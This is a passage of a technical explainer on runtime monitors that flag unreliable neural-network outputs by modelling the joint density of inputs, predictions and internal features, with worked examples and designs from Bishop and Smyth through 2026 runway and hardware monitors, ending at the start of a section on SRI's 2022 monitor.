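# Runtime monitors that model the joint density of a neural network's inputs, outputs and internal features

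## What a runtime monitor does and what a joint density is

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network in service and flags cases where the network's output is likely to be unreliable. It reads the network's inputs, outputs or intermediate calculations, but never changes the network's weights. When it flags a case, the wider system can switch to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as handing control to a person.

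Engineers want such monitors most where a wrong output can hurt someone, as in the perception software of cars, trains and aircraft. Perception is also the hardest thing to monitor. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that ordinary software monitoring checks a measured state against a rule, but if the network in a car's camera system misses a pedestrian, there is no record of the true scene to compare with its output. The monitor has to detect errors indirectly, using a second sensor, the laws of physics, consistency between frames, or an inspection of how the network reached its decision.

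One family of monitors takes the last approach by modeling a joint density, which describes how common each combination of input, predicted output and internal features is. Internal features are the numbers that a hidden layer computes for one input. The monitor learns the joint density from data known to be good, then flags rare combinations. A 2022 monitor from the research institute SRI International belongs to this family.

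### Why a network's confidence is a poor warning

Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each class score and divides each result by their total. The outputs look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, and the largest serves as the network's confidence. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so a network trained on handwritten digits will split 100% among the ten digits even when the picture shows a shoe. Cheng and colleagues gave such a network 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

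Training does not prevent this. It adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels on the training inputs, but does not constrain its outputs on other inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) write in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model of the label given the input may be highly accurate on the training distribution and still carry no guarantee on inputs from any other distribution. Once deployed, the network runs the same fixed computation on every input it receives.

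*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks becomes highly confident far from the data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From there each class score changes at a constant rate, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit, and softmax turns that gap into a confidence approaching 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical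 slopes within a region. A common repair for overconfident networks is to rescale the confidence afterwards by dividing every gap by a constant, but confidence still approaches 100%, only further from the data.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images, but in practice the bounds offer little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until networks trained on four image datasets reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the result to the valid pixel range. The networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the dataset.

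Some methods reduce overconfidence by changing the network itself. Hein and colleagues retrained their network to give low confidence on noise, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. An engineer who cannot change the network needs a second model that describes the familiar data.

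### One feature, two classes

Suppose a network reduces each input to a single number x. For class A this number follows a bell curve with a spread of 1 centred on −2, and for class B the same curve centred on 2; in symbols, N(−2,1) and N(2,1). The two classes are equally common. An ideal classifier compares the heights of the two curves at x, and the logarithm of their ratio (the log-odds for B) works out as

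[(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x.

At x = 7 the log-odds are 28, so the odds in favour of B are more than a trillion to one and the classifier gives B a probability of almost 1. Yet 7 is five spreads from the centre of class B, and hardly any member of B lies that far out. The height of B's curve there is about 1.5 in a million, and the height of A's is about one in a billion billion. The classifier's confidence depends on the ratio of these heights, so it doesn't reflect how small both of them are.

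The height of such a curve is a density, which measures how concentrated probability is at a point. Nalisnick and colleagues note that one gets a probability only by adding up the density over a region. For example, the chance that a member of class B falls between 6.95 and 7.05 is roughly 1.5 in ten million. Densities also depend on the units, so measuring the feature in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100. A monitor therefore relies on comparing the densities of different cases in the same units.

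With two quantities, the feature x and the label y, there are several densities to keep apart. The joint density p(x, y) describes how common each pair is. The marginal density p(x) ignores the label and is the sum of the joint density over all labels. A conditional density fixes one quantity: p(x | y) is the curve of a single class, while p(y | x) gives the probability of each label once x is known. They fit together as

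p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

An ordinary classifier estimates only p(y | x). Dietterich (2021) argues in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* that detecting novel inputs requires p(x), or p(x | y) for each class, and that training for classification provides neither. The joint density determines both.

Monitors usually score novelty with the negative logarithm of the density, which information theorists call surprisal. A higher score means a more unusual combination of values. Here are the scores for four pairs of feature and label in the example.

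| Feature | Label | Confidence in that label | Joint density | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | 99.97% | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 0 | B | 50% | 0.027 | 3.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.03% | 0.000067 | 9.6 |
| 7 | B | almost 100% | 0.00000074 | 14.1 |

The joint density of feature value 2 and label A is low because the two hardly ever occur together, even though each is common on its own. A monitor that modeled only the feature would miss this case. The ideal classifier never produces this pair, but a real network that learned something wrong might.

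Features can also be unremarkable individually but unusual in combination. Dietterich fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to 100 points centred near (2, 2), whose coordinates tend to rise and fall together, and then scores the point (3, −2). Its first coordinate is about one standard deviation above average and its second about two below, neither of which is alarming alone. But it is unusual for one to be high while the other is low, so the point scores 9.6, compared with 2.2 at the centre. Its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a Gaussian in units of the spread in each direction, is almost four.

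A full monitor of this family models the joint density of the input, predicted output and internal features. The network computes the output and features from the input, so much of this information is redundant, and working monitors usually model a part or a compressed version of it.

### Thresholds and error rates

The monitor flags a case when its score exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 6.1 flags everything more than three spreads from the centre of its predicted class. The case at 7 scores well above this threshold. About one ordinary case in 740 also exceeds it, causing a false alarm, which is a flag on a case that the system should have accepted. A missed detection occurs when the monitor accepts a case that it should have flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Engineers normally set the threshold using a calibration set,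 which they keep separate from the fitting set used to estimate the density.

To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

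The other common figure is the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. In most of the image literature, "positive" means a good case that the monitor accepts. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of good cases pass, and count the share of bad cases that the monitor rejects. Dietterich instead sets the threshold to detect 95% of novel cases and reports the resulting false alarms, which he considers the most relevant measure for safety. The two figures measure different things, so a reader has to check which one a paper uses.

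A monitor can have a fairly high AUROC but a low true negative rate when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used the network's confidence alone to separate these from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.85, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers, a true negative rate of 22%. A 95% acceptance rate also causes frequent false alarms in operation. At ten camera frames a second, which Cheng and colleagues consider realistic for a driving system, flagging one good frame in twenty means about thirty false alarms a minute.

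### Three questions that a monitor may answer

All these measures require deciding which cases count as bad, and the literature has been careless about this. A monitor may be designed to detect inputs from a foreign source, unusual responses inside the network, or wrong outputs.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, but the boundary between the two can be hard to draw. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs step by step, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in this progression marks the point at which the photographs become OOD. They propose checking directly whether the network is wrong. A network's scope is the set of inputs on which its output matches the truth, and any other input is out-of-model-scope. This definition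 depends on the network, since another network trained on the same data will fail on different inputs.

A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, as it did with most of the mildly brightened photographs, and a monitor that rejects such inputs makes the system less available without making it safer. A network may also fail on a familiar input, and an OOD monitor lets that error through by design. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) observes that such failures occur even in training data, because classifiers are rarely perfect on the examples they learned from. In the one-feature example, the ideal classifier mislabels about 2.3% of ordinary cases, those that fall on the wrong side of zero, and the threshold of 6.1 catches almost none of them. Conversely, the case at 7 might be a rare but genuine member of B, in which case its label was right.

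An unfamiliar input does not always produce unusual internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a distance in feature space measures only how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and that nothing in training requires a network to learn features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. If the features do not contain a difference, no density model fitted to them can recover it. In one of their tests, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

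In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, aviation engineers Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the OOD label only to monitors that examine just the input. They argue that an unusual pattern of internal features may come from an unfamiliar input or from the network misreading a familiar one, and that the monitor cannot tell which. They therefore class feature monitors as out-of-model-scope monitors and want them judged by whether the network's predictions were right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead uses *out-of-model-scope* for inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output stage relies on, whether or not the prediction is correct. The definition based on correct predictions, from Guérin and colleagues, is easier to test because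 it needs only labelled data and the network's predictions.

A joint density of features and output measures how unusual the network's response is. This is indirect evidence about where the input came from and whether the output is correct, and only experiments can show how strong that evidence is.

### Origins in pipelines and antennas

Researchers were using densities to check neural networks by the early 1990s. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), first presented in 1993, addressed the difficulty in industry of showing that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, examined how input novelty relates to output reliability, and demonstrated a quantitative novelty test on a network that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues credit him with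 the rule, adopted in later work, of fitting a density to the training inputs and refusing to predict where it is low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples there.

Padhraic Smyth of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came to a similar idea from the large antennas that track spacecraft. A neural network there sorted four-second windows of sensor data into normal operation and three known faults. But an antenna can fail in thousands of ways, and a network of this kind, Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, remarks, has no built-in mechanism for noticing data unlike its training set. So he added an "unknown" state and a second model, a Gaussian mixture (a density made by adding several weighted Gaussian clouds) fitted to the sensor features. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the unknown state:

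p(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) p(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) p(unknown) + p(x | known) p(known)].

The neural network divides the remaining probability among the known states. Multiplying an input density by a class model gives a joint density, as in the earlier formula, though Smyth did not use that term.

In a test on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, the combined model assigned a stretch of data between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown state. A later inspection of the sensor record found large disturbances of unknown origin there, although the detection had first looked like a false alarm. Without the density model, the system also detected something abnormal but classified it as one of the known faults. The density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined model but was much worse at distinguishing between known faults.

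Smyth's formula requires a density for data of unknown origin. He called choosing one basically ill-posed and settled for a uniform density within bounds. Setting a threshold on the density of the known data instead would only move the difficulty to choosing the threshold. He also acknowledged that density models scale poorly as the number of features grows, so his mixture covered only 2 of the 12 features the neural network used, the two judged most sensitive to changes in the system.

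## Design choices: what the monitor watches and how it models it

Smyth had to decide which sensor features to watch and how to describe their normal values. Anyone building this kind of monitor faces the same two decisions and can make them almost independently. For example, a simple range of normal values can describe the brightness of an image, the activity of a hidden neuron or the confidence of the output.

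### Which signals to watch

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, classifies monitors by which part of the perception pipeline they observe and whether they need training beforehand. Dario and colleagues classify them into three groups by the threat they address. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors work outside the network and check whether the system is in the conditions its engineers intended, using rules about position, speed or weather and usually extra sensors. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors use only the network's input. Out-of-model-scope monitors have four branches. Feature-based methods, which include most density monitors, learn what the features look like when predictions are correct. Confidence-score methods put a threshold on the network's confidence, while uncertainty-based methods estimate uncertainty in other ways, such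 as comparing several networks. Consistency-based methods look for incoherent outputs, such as an object that vanishes between video frames.

The input contains all the information the system has about a case, including details that the network ignores, and a monitor can check it before the network runs. But an image has thousands of pixel values, and few of them matter to the decision. Hidden layers near the output are smaller and reflect the classes more directly. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues monitored single layers of an eight-layer digit classifier and got a much better detection rate from the eighth layer than from the fifth. The output takes the least computation to monitor, but it is subject to the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved.

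A monitor can also watch attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In the simplest case, the class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden features, and a feature's attribution is its value times its weight. For example, a feature with value 3 and weights of 2 for "stop sign" and −0.5 for "speed limit" contributes 6 to the first score and −1.5 to the second. Attributions therefore depend on both the features and the predicted class. For earlier layers, computing them requires the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which takes an extra backward pass through the network.

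A monitor that watches several layers needs a way to combine them. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) considered joining the features of all watched layers into one list, which preserves the dependencies between layers but is much harder to model. They instead gave each layer its own monitor and accepted an input only if every monitor accepted it.

### Splitting the joint density into factors

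Let x be the input, h the internal features and y the predicted output. The joint density splits into three factors:

p(x, h, y) = p(y) · p(h | y) · p(x | h, y).

The novelty score is the negative logarithm of the product, so each factor adds its own term, and a designer who drops a factor removes that term from the score.

The factor p(y) measures how common each predicted class is. It makes a class that accounts for 1% of the fitting set score 3.9 higher than one that accounts for 50%, even if its features are perfectly typical. Most designs leave this term out because it would penalise every ambulance for being rarer than a car. The factor p(h | y) describes the features that usually accompany each predicted class, and it is the core of most monitors in this family. The last factor, p(x | h, y), covers whatever the input contains beyond the features. Most designs drop it as well, because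 it requires a model of whole images. This leaves the monitor with no evidence beyond the features, a limitation that Li and colleagues described.

Designers can also split the joint density in the order the network computes, as p(x) · p(h | x) · p(y | h). For an ordinary network the second and third factors are trivial, since x fixes h and h fixes y. In principle, the predicted class therefore adds no information to the complete features, but conditioning on it still helps in practice. Designers can fit a simple model to each class instead of one complicated model to all classes. They usually fit each model to examples whose true label is that class, so if the network mislabels a cat as a dog, the monitor compares the cat's features with those of real dogs. When a monitor watches only a few summary numbers, these no longer determine the class, so an unusual pairing of numbers and class becomes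 informative.

With several layers, h stands for the lists h₁, h₂ and so on, and p(h) splits further into p(h₁) · p(h₂ | h₁) · p(h₃ | h₂) · … . Monitors that treat layers separately use p(h₁) · p(h₂) · p(h₃) · … instead, which ignores how each layer's features depend on those of the layer before.

### Activation patterns and boxes

The simplest descriptions record only which feature values have occurred, not how often. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each neuron in a late ReLU layer to one bit, which is 1 if the neuron's value is positive and 0 otherwise. After training, the method runs the training set through the network and stores, for each class, the bit patterns of all correctly classified examples. At runtime, the monitor warns if a new input's pattern is not in the stored set for the predicted class.

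Requiring an exact match would be too strict. The watched layer in Cheng and colleagues' digit classifier has 40 neurons, which allow about a trillion patterns, but the training set has only 60,000 images. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one by at most a few bits. If the stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of one bit adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and a tolerance of two bits, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns. Cheng and colleagues chose the tolerance on a validation set, widening it until a warning was reasonably likely to coincide with an error. Raising the tolerance from zero to two bits cut the share of ordinary digits that triggered a warning from 7.66% to 0.6%.

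They stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compressed flow chart that tests one neuron at a time. A lookup needs at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers they kept only the neurons whose values most affect the class score, as measured by the score's derivative with respect to each neuron.

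Henzinger and colleagues kept the actual feature values and enclosed them in boxes. For each class, they clustered the features of correctly classified training examples and recorded the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. Their example has two features and one cluster per class. The first class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second; the other class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. An input with features (0.45, 0.50) passes if the network predicts the first class and triggers a warning if it predicts the second. An input with features (0.20, 0.40) is outside both boxes, so it triggers a warning either way.

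A box needs only two numbers per feature and accepts every example used to build it, but it ignores how features combine. Dietterich's point, high in one coordinate and low in the other, would probably sit inside a box drawn around his 100 points, although it lies far from all of them. Clustering helps because several small boxes fit a slanted cloud better than one large box. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on the sums and differences of every pair of features. On the digits, boxes in four layers detected more novel inputs and raised fewer false warnings than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds rather than 121. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that a threshold on softmax confidence is itself a box on the output layer that limits only the predicted class's score.

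Patterns and boxes record where p(h | y) is above zero but not how large it is, so a feature combination that occurred once in training counts as much as one that occurred ten thousand times.

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) combined ranges with probabilities. They compressed each layer to a few features, cut each feature's range into intervals, and counted how often each interval occurs for every combination of intervals in the previous layer. The resulting tables form a Bayesian network, which builds a joint probability by multiplying conditional ones. The network can extend from the first layer to the output label, so it covers features and output together, but it assumes that features within a layer are independent once the previous layer is known. The size of the tables also limits the approach, since three features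 with five intervals each already give 125 combinations for the next layer to depend on.

Berthier and colleagues' monitor flags an input only when its joint probability is exactly zero, which happens when at least one step along the network never occurred in the fitting set. The flag therefore ignores how often each step occurred, although the model's probabilities include this information. They also propose refitting the probability tables on data from operation and comparing them with the originals, to detect a gradual change in the environment that no single input would reveal.

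### One Gaussian per neuron or per class

A Gaussian describes a neuron's typical value and spread, and its density falls off smoothly, whereas a box has a hard boundary. Hashemi and colleagues fitted one to each neuron for each class. At runtime, the monitor counts the neurons whose values lie within two standard deviations of their means for the predicted class, a range that should hold about 95% of ordinary values. Requiring every neuron to be in range would reject most ordinary inputs, since 40 independent neurons would all be in range only about 13% of the time, so the required count has to be set from data.

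This design models p(h | y) as if the neurons were independent, and Hashemi and colleagues name correlations as the natural next step. One Gaussian over the whole layer includes them. It has a mean μ for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

M² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and the novelty score for that class equals M²/2 plus a constant. If all classes share the same Σ, the constant is the same for each, so ranking inputs by distance and ranking them by density give the same order.

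The best-known monitor of this type is a 2018 design by Kimin Lee and colleagues. *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as measuring the distance to the nearest class at each layer, then adding up these distances with weights learned from examples of out-of-distribution data. Because it uses the nearest class, the monitor ignores whether the features match the network's output. If the network labels an input "dog" but the features are typical of cats, the distance to the nearest class is small and the monitor doesn't flag the input. Measuring the distance to the predicted class would catch the mismatch.

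### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate makes no assumption about the overall shape. It places a small Gaussian bump on every stored example and averages the bumps. For one feature with stored values v₁ to vₙ, the density at v is

p(v) = [K((v − v₁)/b) + … + K((v − vₙ)/b)] / (n b),

where K is the standard bell curve and b, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. With stored values 1, 2 and 4 and a bandwidth of 1, the density is 0.23 at 2 and 0.0015 at 7. A narrow bandwidth gives a spiky curve that rises only near stored examples, while a wide one blurs real gaps.

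Surprise adequacy, a measure from software testing, is the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate of a layer's features, fitted to training examples of the predicted class. This makes it the novelty score for p(h | y) at one layer.

SelfChecker, presented in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021), uses the same estimates but fits one density for every combination of layer and class. Before fitting, it averages each channel of a convolutional layer down to one number and discards neurons that hardly vary. For a new input, SelfChecker finds the class with the highest density at each layer. If that class differs from the network's prediction in at least half of the selected layers, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm, which a further check on other layers confirms or cancels. It can also suggest an alternative label.

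SelfChecker uses a different selection of layers for each predicted class. It tries every combination on a validation set and keeps the one that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. For a 20-layer network, that means more than a million combinations per class, but the search runs before deployment.

Comparing densities between classes is different from checking whether the density is low. In the one-feature example, the case at 7 is unusual, but its density would still be highest under B, so the layer's class would match the network's prediction. SelfChecker thus detects disagreement between layers, and can miss a strange input that doesn't cause any. Steering networks output an angle rather than a class, so for them Xiao and colleagues switched to a threshold on the density itself.

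### Gaussian mixtures linked across layers

A Gaussian mixture, typically with tens or hundreds of components, is a middle option between fitting one Gaussian per class and placing a kernel on every example. Xu and colleagues fitted a mixture to each watched layer and linked the layers in a model called the Latent Sequential Gaussian Mixture. They criticize the Mahalanobis monitor for adding up layer scores, which ignores how an input moves from one layer to the next.

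To fit the monitor, the designer first runs the fitting set through the network and records the features at each watched layer, typically the last layer of each main block. The designer then uses a standard algorithm to fit a mixture to each layer's features, which gives every cluster a weight, a centre and a covariance. Xu and colleagues used 50 to 200 clusters per layer, depending on the number of classes, and recommend a method that sets the number automatically. Finally, the designer counts how often examples in each cluster of one layer land in each cluster of the next, and converts the counts to proportions, which form the transition table.

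A new input does not belong to one cluster with certainty, so the model considers every path it might have taken. For a path through clusters z₁, z₂, …, zₘ, it multiplies the weight of the first cluster, the transition proportions along the path, and the density of the observed features under each cluster. The joint density is the sum over all paths:

p(h₁, …, hₘ) = Σ p(z₁) p(h₁ | z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) p(h₂ | z₂) · … · p(zₘ | zₘ₋₁) p(hₘ | zₘ).

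In a simple example, two layers have one feature each. Each layer has a "low" cluster, N(−2,1), and a "high" cluster, N(2,1), and the clusters have equal weight at the first layer. In the fitting set, 99% of examples stay on the same side from the first layer to the second, and 1% switch. A new input has the value 2 at the first layer and −2 at the second.

| Path | First weight | Density at layer 1 | Transition | Density at layer 2 | Product |
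|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low → low | 0.5 | 0.000134 | 0.99 | 0.399 | 0.0000264 |
| low → high | 0.5 | 0.000134 | 0.01 | 0.000134 | 0.00000000009 |
| high → low | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.01 | 0.399 | 0.000796 |
| high → high | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.99 | 0.000134 | 0.0000264 |

The products add up to 0.00085, which gives a novelty score of 7.1. An input with the value 2 at both layers has a density of 0.079 and a score of 2.5. A separate mixture for each layer would give both inputs the same score of 3.2, because 2 and −2 are equally common at the second layer. Both inputs would also have a distance of zero to the nearest cluster. Only the transition table contains the information that hardly any familiar input goes from a high value at the first layer to a low value at the second.

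Listing all paths soon becomes impossible, since four layers with 50 clusters each have 6.25 million. Xu and colleagues avoid this with a recursion borrowed from hidden Markov models, which carries forward one running total per cluster:

α₁(z₁) = p(z₁) p(h₁ | z₁)

αᵢ(zᵢ) = p(hᵢ | zᵢ) · Σ p(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁) αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁).

In the example, the totals after the first layer are 0.000067 for low and 0.199 for high. At the second layer, the total for low is 0.399 × (0.99 × 0.000067 + 0.01 × 0.199), or 0.00082, and the total for high is 0.000026. Their sum is again 0.00085. One version of the formula in the paper also multiplies by the overall weight of every later cluster. The recursion omits these weights because the densities would not add up to one with them included. The paper describes the amount of computation as proportional to the number of clusters, but each step of the recursion visits every pair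 of clusters, so the computation for the recursion grows with the square of that number. Measured running times did grow linearly, probably because evaluating the Gaussians takes far longer than the recursion.

The model links layers only through cluster membership, so it misses inputs that move unusually within a cluster. It covers p(h₁, …, hₘ) but leaves out the predicted class y and the remainder of x. Another table, giving the share of each predicted class in each cluster of the last layer, would be an easy way to add y. Part of the motivation for the model is also weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues observed that photographs of house numbers crowded into a few transition paths of a CIFAR-10 network, while familiar images spread over many. But the monitor scores one input at a time, so it cannot detect crowding. The pattern helps only if those few paths are rare among familiar images.

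### Normalizing flows and energy-based models

A normalizing flow learns the shape of the density with a neural network of its own. The network f must be invertible, and training adjusts it until familiar features h, passed through f, look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density then follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(h) = log N(f(h); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂h|.

The second term corrects for how the transformation stretches or squeezes values. Suppose a positive feature becomes Gaussian after taking its logarithm. The values 0.135 and 7.39 have logarithms −2 and 2, equally far from the centre. But the logarithm spreads out small values and squeezes large ones, so the density is 0.40 at 0.135 and only 0.0073 at 7.39. Without the correction, a monitor would treat the two values as equally unusual.

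The determinant would take a lot of computation for a general network, so flows use simple layers that leave half of the numbers unchanged and use them to shift and rescale the other half. This makes both the inverse and the determinant easy to compute. Feeding the predicted class into these layers turns the model of p(h) into one of p(h | y). A flow can also take the raw input and model p(x). It can fit curved and skewed distributions that a mixture with a few components can't, but the designer has to train and validate a second network.

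An energy-based model starts from any function that gives each combination a number, called its energy, and treats low energy as high probability. A classifier already provides such a function. If s(x, y) is its score for class y before softmax, one can define

p(x, y) = exp(s(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the total over all inputs and classes. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the ordinary softmax output, p(y | x). The sum itself, without the division, gives p(x) up to the factor Z. Nobody can compute Z for images, but it is the same for every input, so a monitor can rank cases without it. This is the only description here that covers input and label together without any separate model of the features.

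A serious gap in this approach is that ordinary training does not determine an input's energy, because the training loss depends only on the softmax output. Class scores of 5 and 1 produce the same softmax output as scores of 15 and 11, 98.2% for the first class, but the energy formula makes the second input about 22,000 times as probable as the first. For the energies to be meaningful, the network must be trained to give familiar inputs low energy and others high energy. A monitor that does not change the deployed network must therefore either train a separate energy model or use the existing scores as they are. Dario and colleagues classify energy scores computed from the existing class scores as a confidence-score method, alongside softmax thresholds.

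### Two designs from 2026

Recent monitors are simpler than the most elaborate of these models. Dario and colleagues built three monitors, run in series, for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude fall within a cone of permitted approaches, with limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. The second reduces the image to four numbers (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), fits a distribution to each from the training images, and rejects an image if any number falls in the extreme tails. These two run before the network, so a rejected image needs no further computing.

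The third monitor runs afterwards and uses boxes around the values in the network's last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues built these boxes only from correct detections, those in which the predicted and true runway outlines shared at least 70% of their combined area. They had also removed the 36% of training images that lay outside the approach cone. Both filters matter because a monitor accepts whatever its fitting set contains. The three monitors cover operating conditions, input and features, but each makes its decision separately, so none would detect an unusual combination of an ordinary image and ordinary features.

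*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) combines input, feature and output signals in a single monitor that takes up only a small part of a chip. It tracks eight numbers: the mean and spread of the input; the mean activation and share of zeros in the first convolutional layer; the largest activation in a later layer; and the output's top confidence, its margin over the second-highest confidence, and the output's entropy. The monitor stores a normal range for each number for each predicted class, and flags an input if any number falls outside its range.

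The ranges come from 50,000 training images in ten classes. To hold false alarms to 1%, Sateesan and Dushku split that 1% equally among the lower and upper limits on eight numbers, so each limit may exclude 0.0625% of the images. Each class has about 5,000 images, so roughly three extreme images determine each limit.

The hardware compares each of the eight numbers with 20 stored thresholds, the lower and upper limits for all ten classes, to produce 160 bits. A template for each class sets which bits must be 1, which must be 0 and which do not matter. Checking the templates takes two clock cycles, and the thresholds and templates fit in 5,760 bits, less than a kilobyte. The two cycles cover only the decision, because the prototype still computes the eight numbers in software on an ordinary processor.

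This design monitors the input, the features and the output together, and conditions them all on the predicted class. Its coverage is close to that of the full joint density, but its model is crude because it treats the eight numbers as independent and records only their limits. Sateesan and Dushku defend flagging an input when any one number is out of range. When they severely altered the contrast of images, the spread of the input alone detected 82.4% of them, while a Mahalanobis distance over all eight numbers detected 27.6%, because seven ordinary values diluted the unusual one. Keeping separate ranges for each class also helped against one type of deliberate attack, detecting 16.1% of successful cases compared with 4.1% for a single set of ranges.

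### What each design stores and computes

The designs differ most in memory. The figures below assume 100 features per layer, ten classes, 50,000 fitting examples split evenly among the classes, and a full covariance matrix for every cluster in a mixture. They exclude feature extraction.

| Design | What it keeps of the joint density | Numbers stored | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | Region of on/off features for each class | Depends on the data | At most 100 yes-or-no tests |
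| One box per class | Range of each feature for each class | 2,000 | At most 200 comparisons |
| One Gaussian per neuron and class | Each feature given the class, separately | 2,000 | 200 comparisons and a count |
| One Gaussian per class, shared covariance | All features given the class | 6,050 | About 10,000 multiplications per class checked |
| Kernel density estimate | All features given the class | 5 million | 500,000 differences per class checked |
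| Mixture of 50 clusters | All features, without the class | 258,000 | About 500,000 multiplications |
| Linked mixtures over four layers | Features of all four layers, without the class | 1.04 million | About 2 million multiplications |
| Normalizing flow | Features or input, with or without the class | Weights of a second network | One pass through that network |
| Energy from existing class scores | Input and class, up to a constant | None | Ten exponentials and a sum |

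Only the kernel estimate has to keep the fitting examples, so its memory and running time grow with every example added. A box or a Gaussian stays the same size regardless of how much data it was fitted to. Henzinger and colleagues' box checks took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, while SelfChecker's kernel-based checks added about 35 milliseconds on a server. At ten camera frames a second, 35 milliseconds is about a third of the time available for each frame.

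## A worked case: the 2022 SRI monitor

Most monitors in this family model only part of the joint density. In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2022) set out to model the full joint density of the input, the network's decision, and attributions that explain the decision. The team came from SRI International and two US defence organisations. Their monitor uses a density model to check individual images and a graph network to check whether the objects in a scene belong together.

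### Expectation, surprise and the Uber crash

The design borrows from predictive processing, a theory of perception that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. On this theory, the brain uses a model of its surroundings to predict sensory input and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Roy and colleagues apply the idea to finding traffic lanes. Software that searches every camera frame from scratch for painted lines wastes effort and loses the lane where the paint has worn away. Software with a model of the road can predict where the lines should be and measure how far the new frame departs from the prediction. If the error is small, the system adjusts the model. A large error means that either the world has changed or the perception software has made a mistake, and in both cases the system should not rely on the network. In *Model-Centered Assurance*, a set of SRI slides,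 Jha, Rushby and Shankar also propose using prediction error to update the model and detect faults.

The monitor's two-part design comes from dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularised as fast and slow thinking. The density model is the fast, automatic check, and the graph network is the slower, more deliberate one. Roy and colleagues argue that the design is good engineering regardless of its resemblance to the brain.

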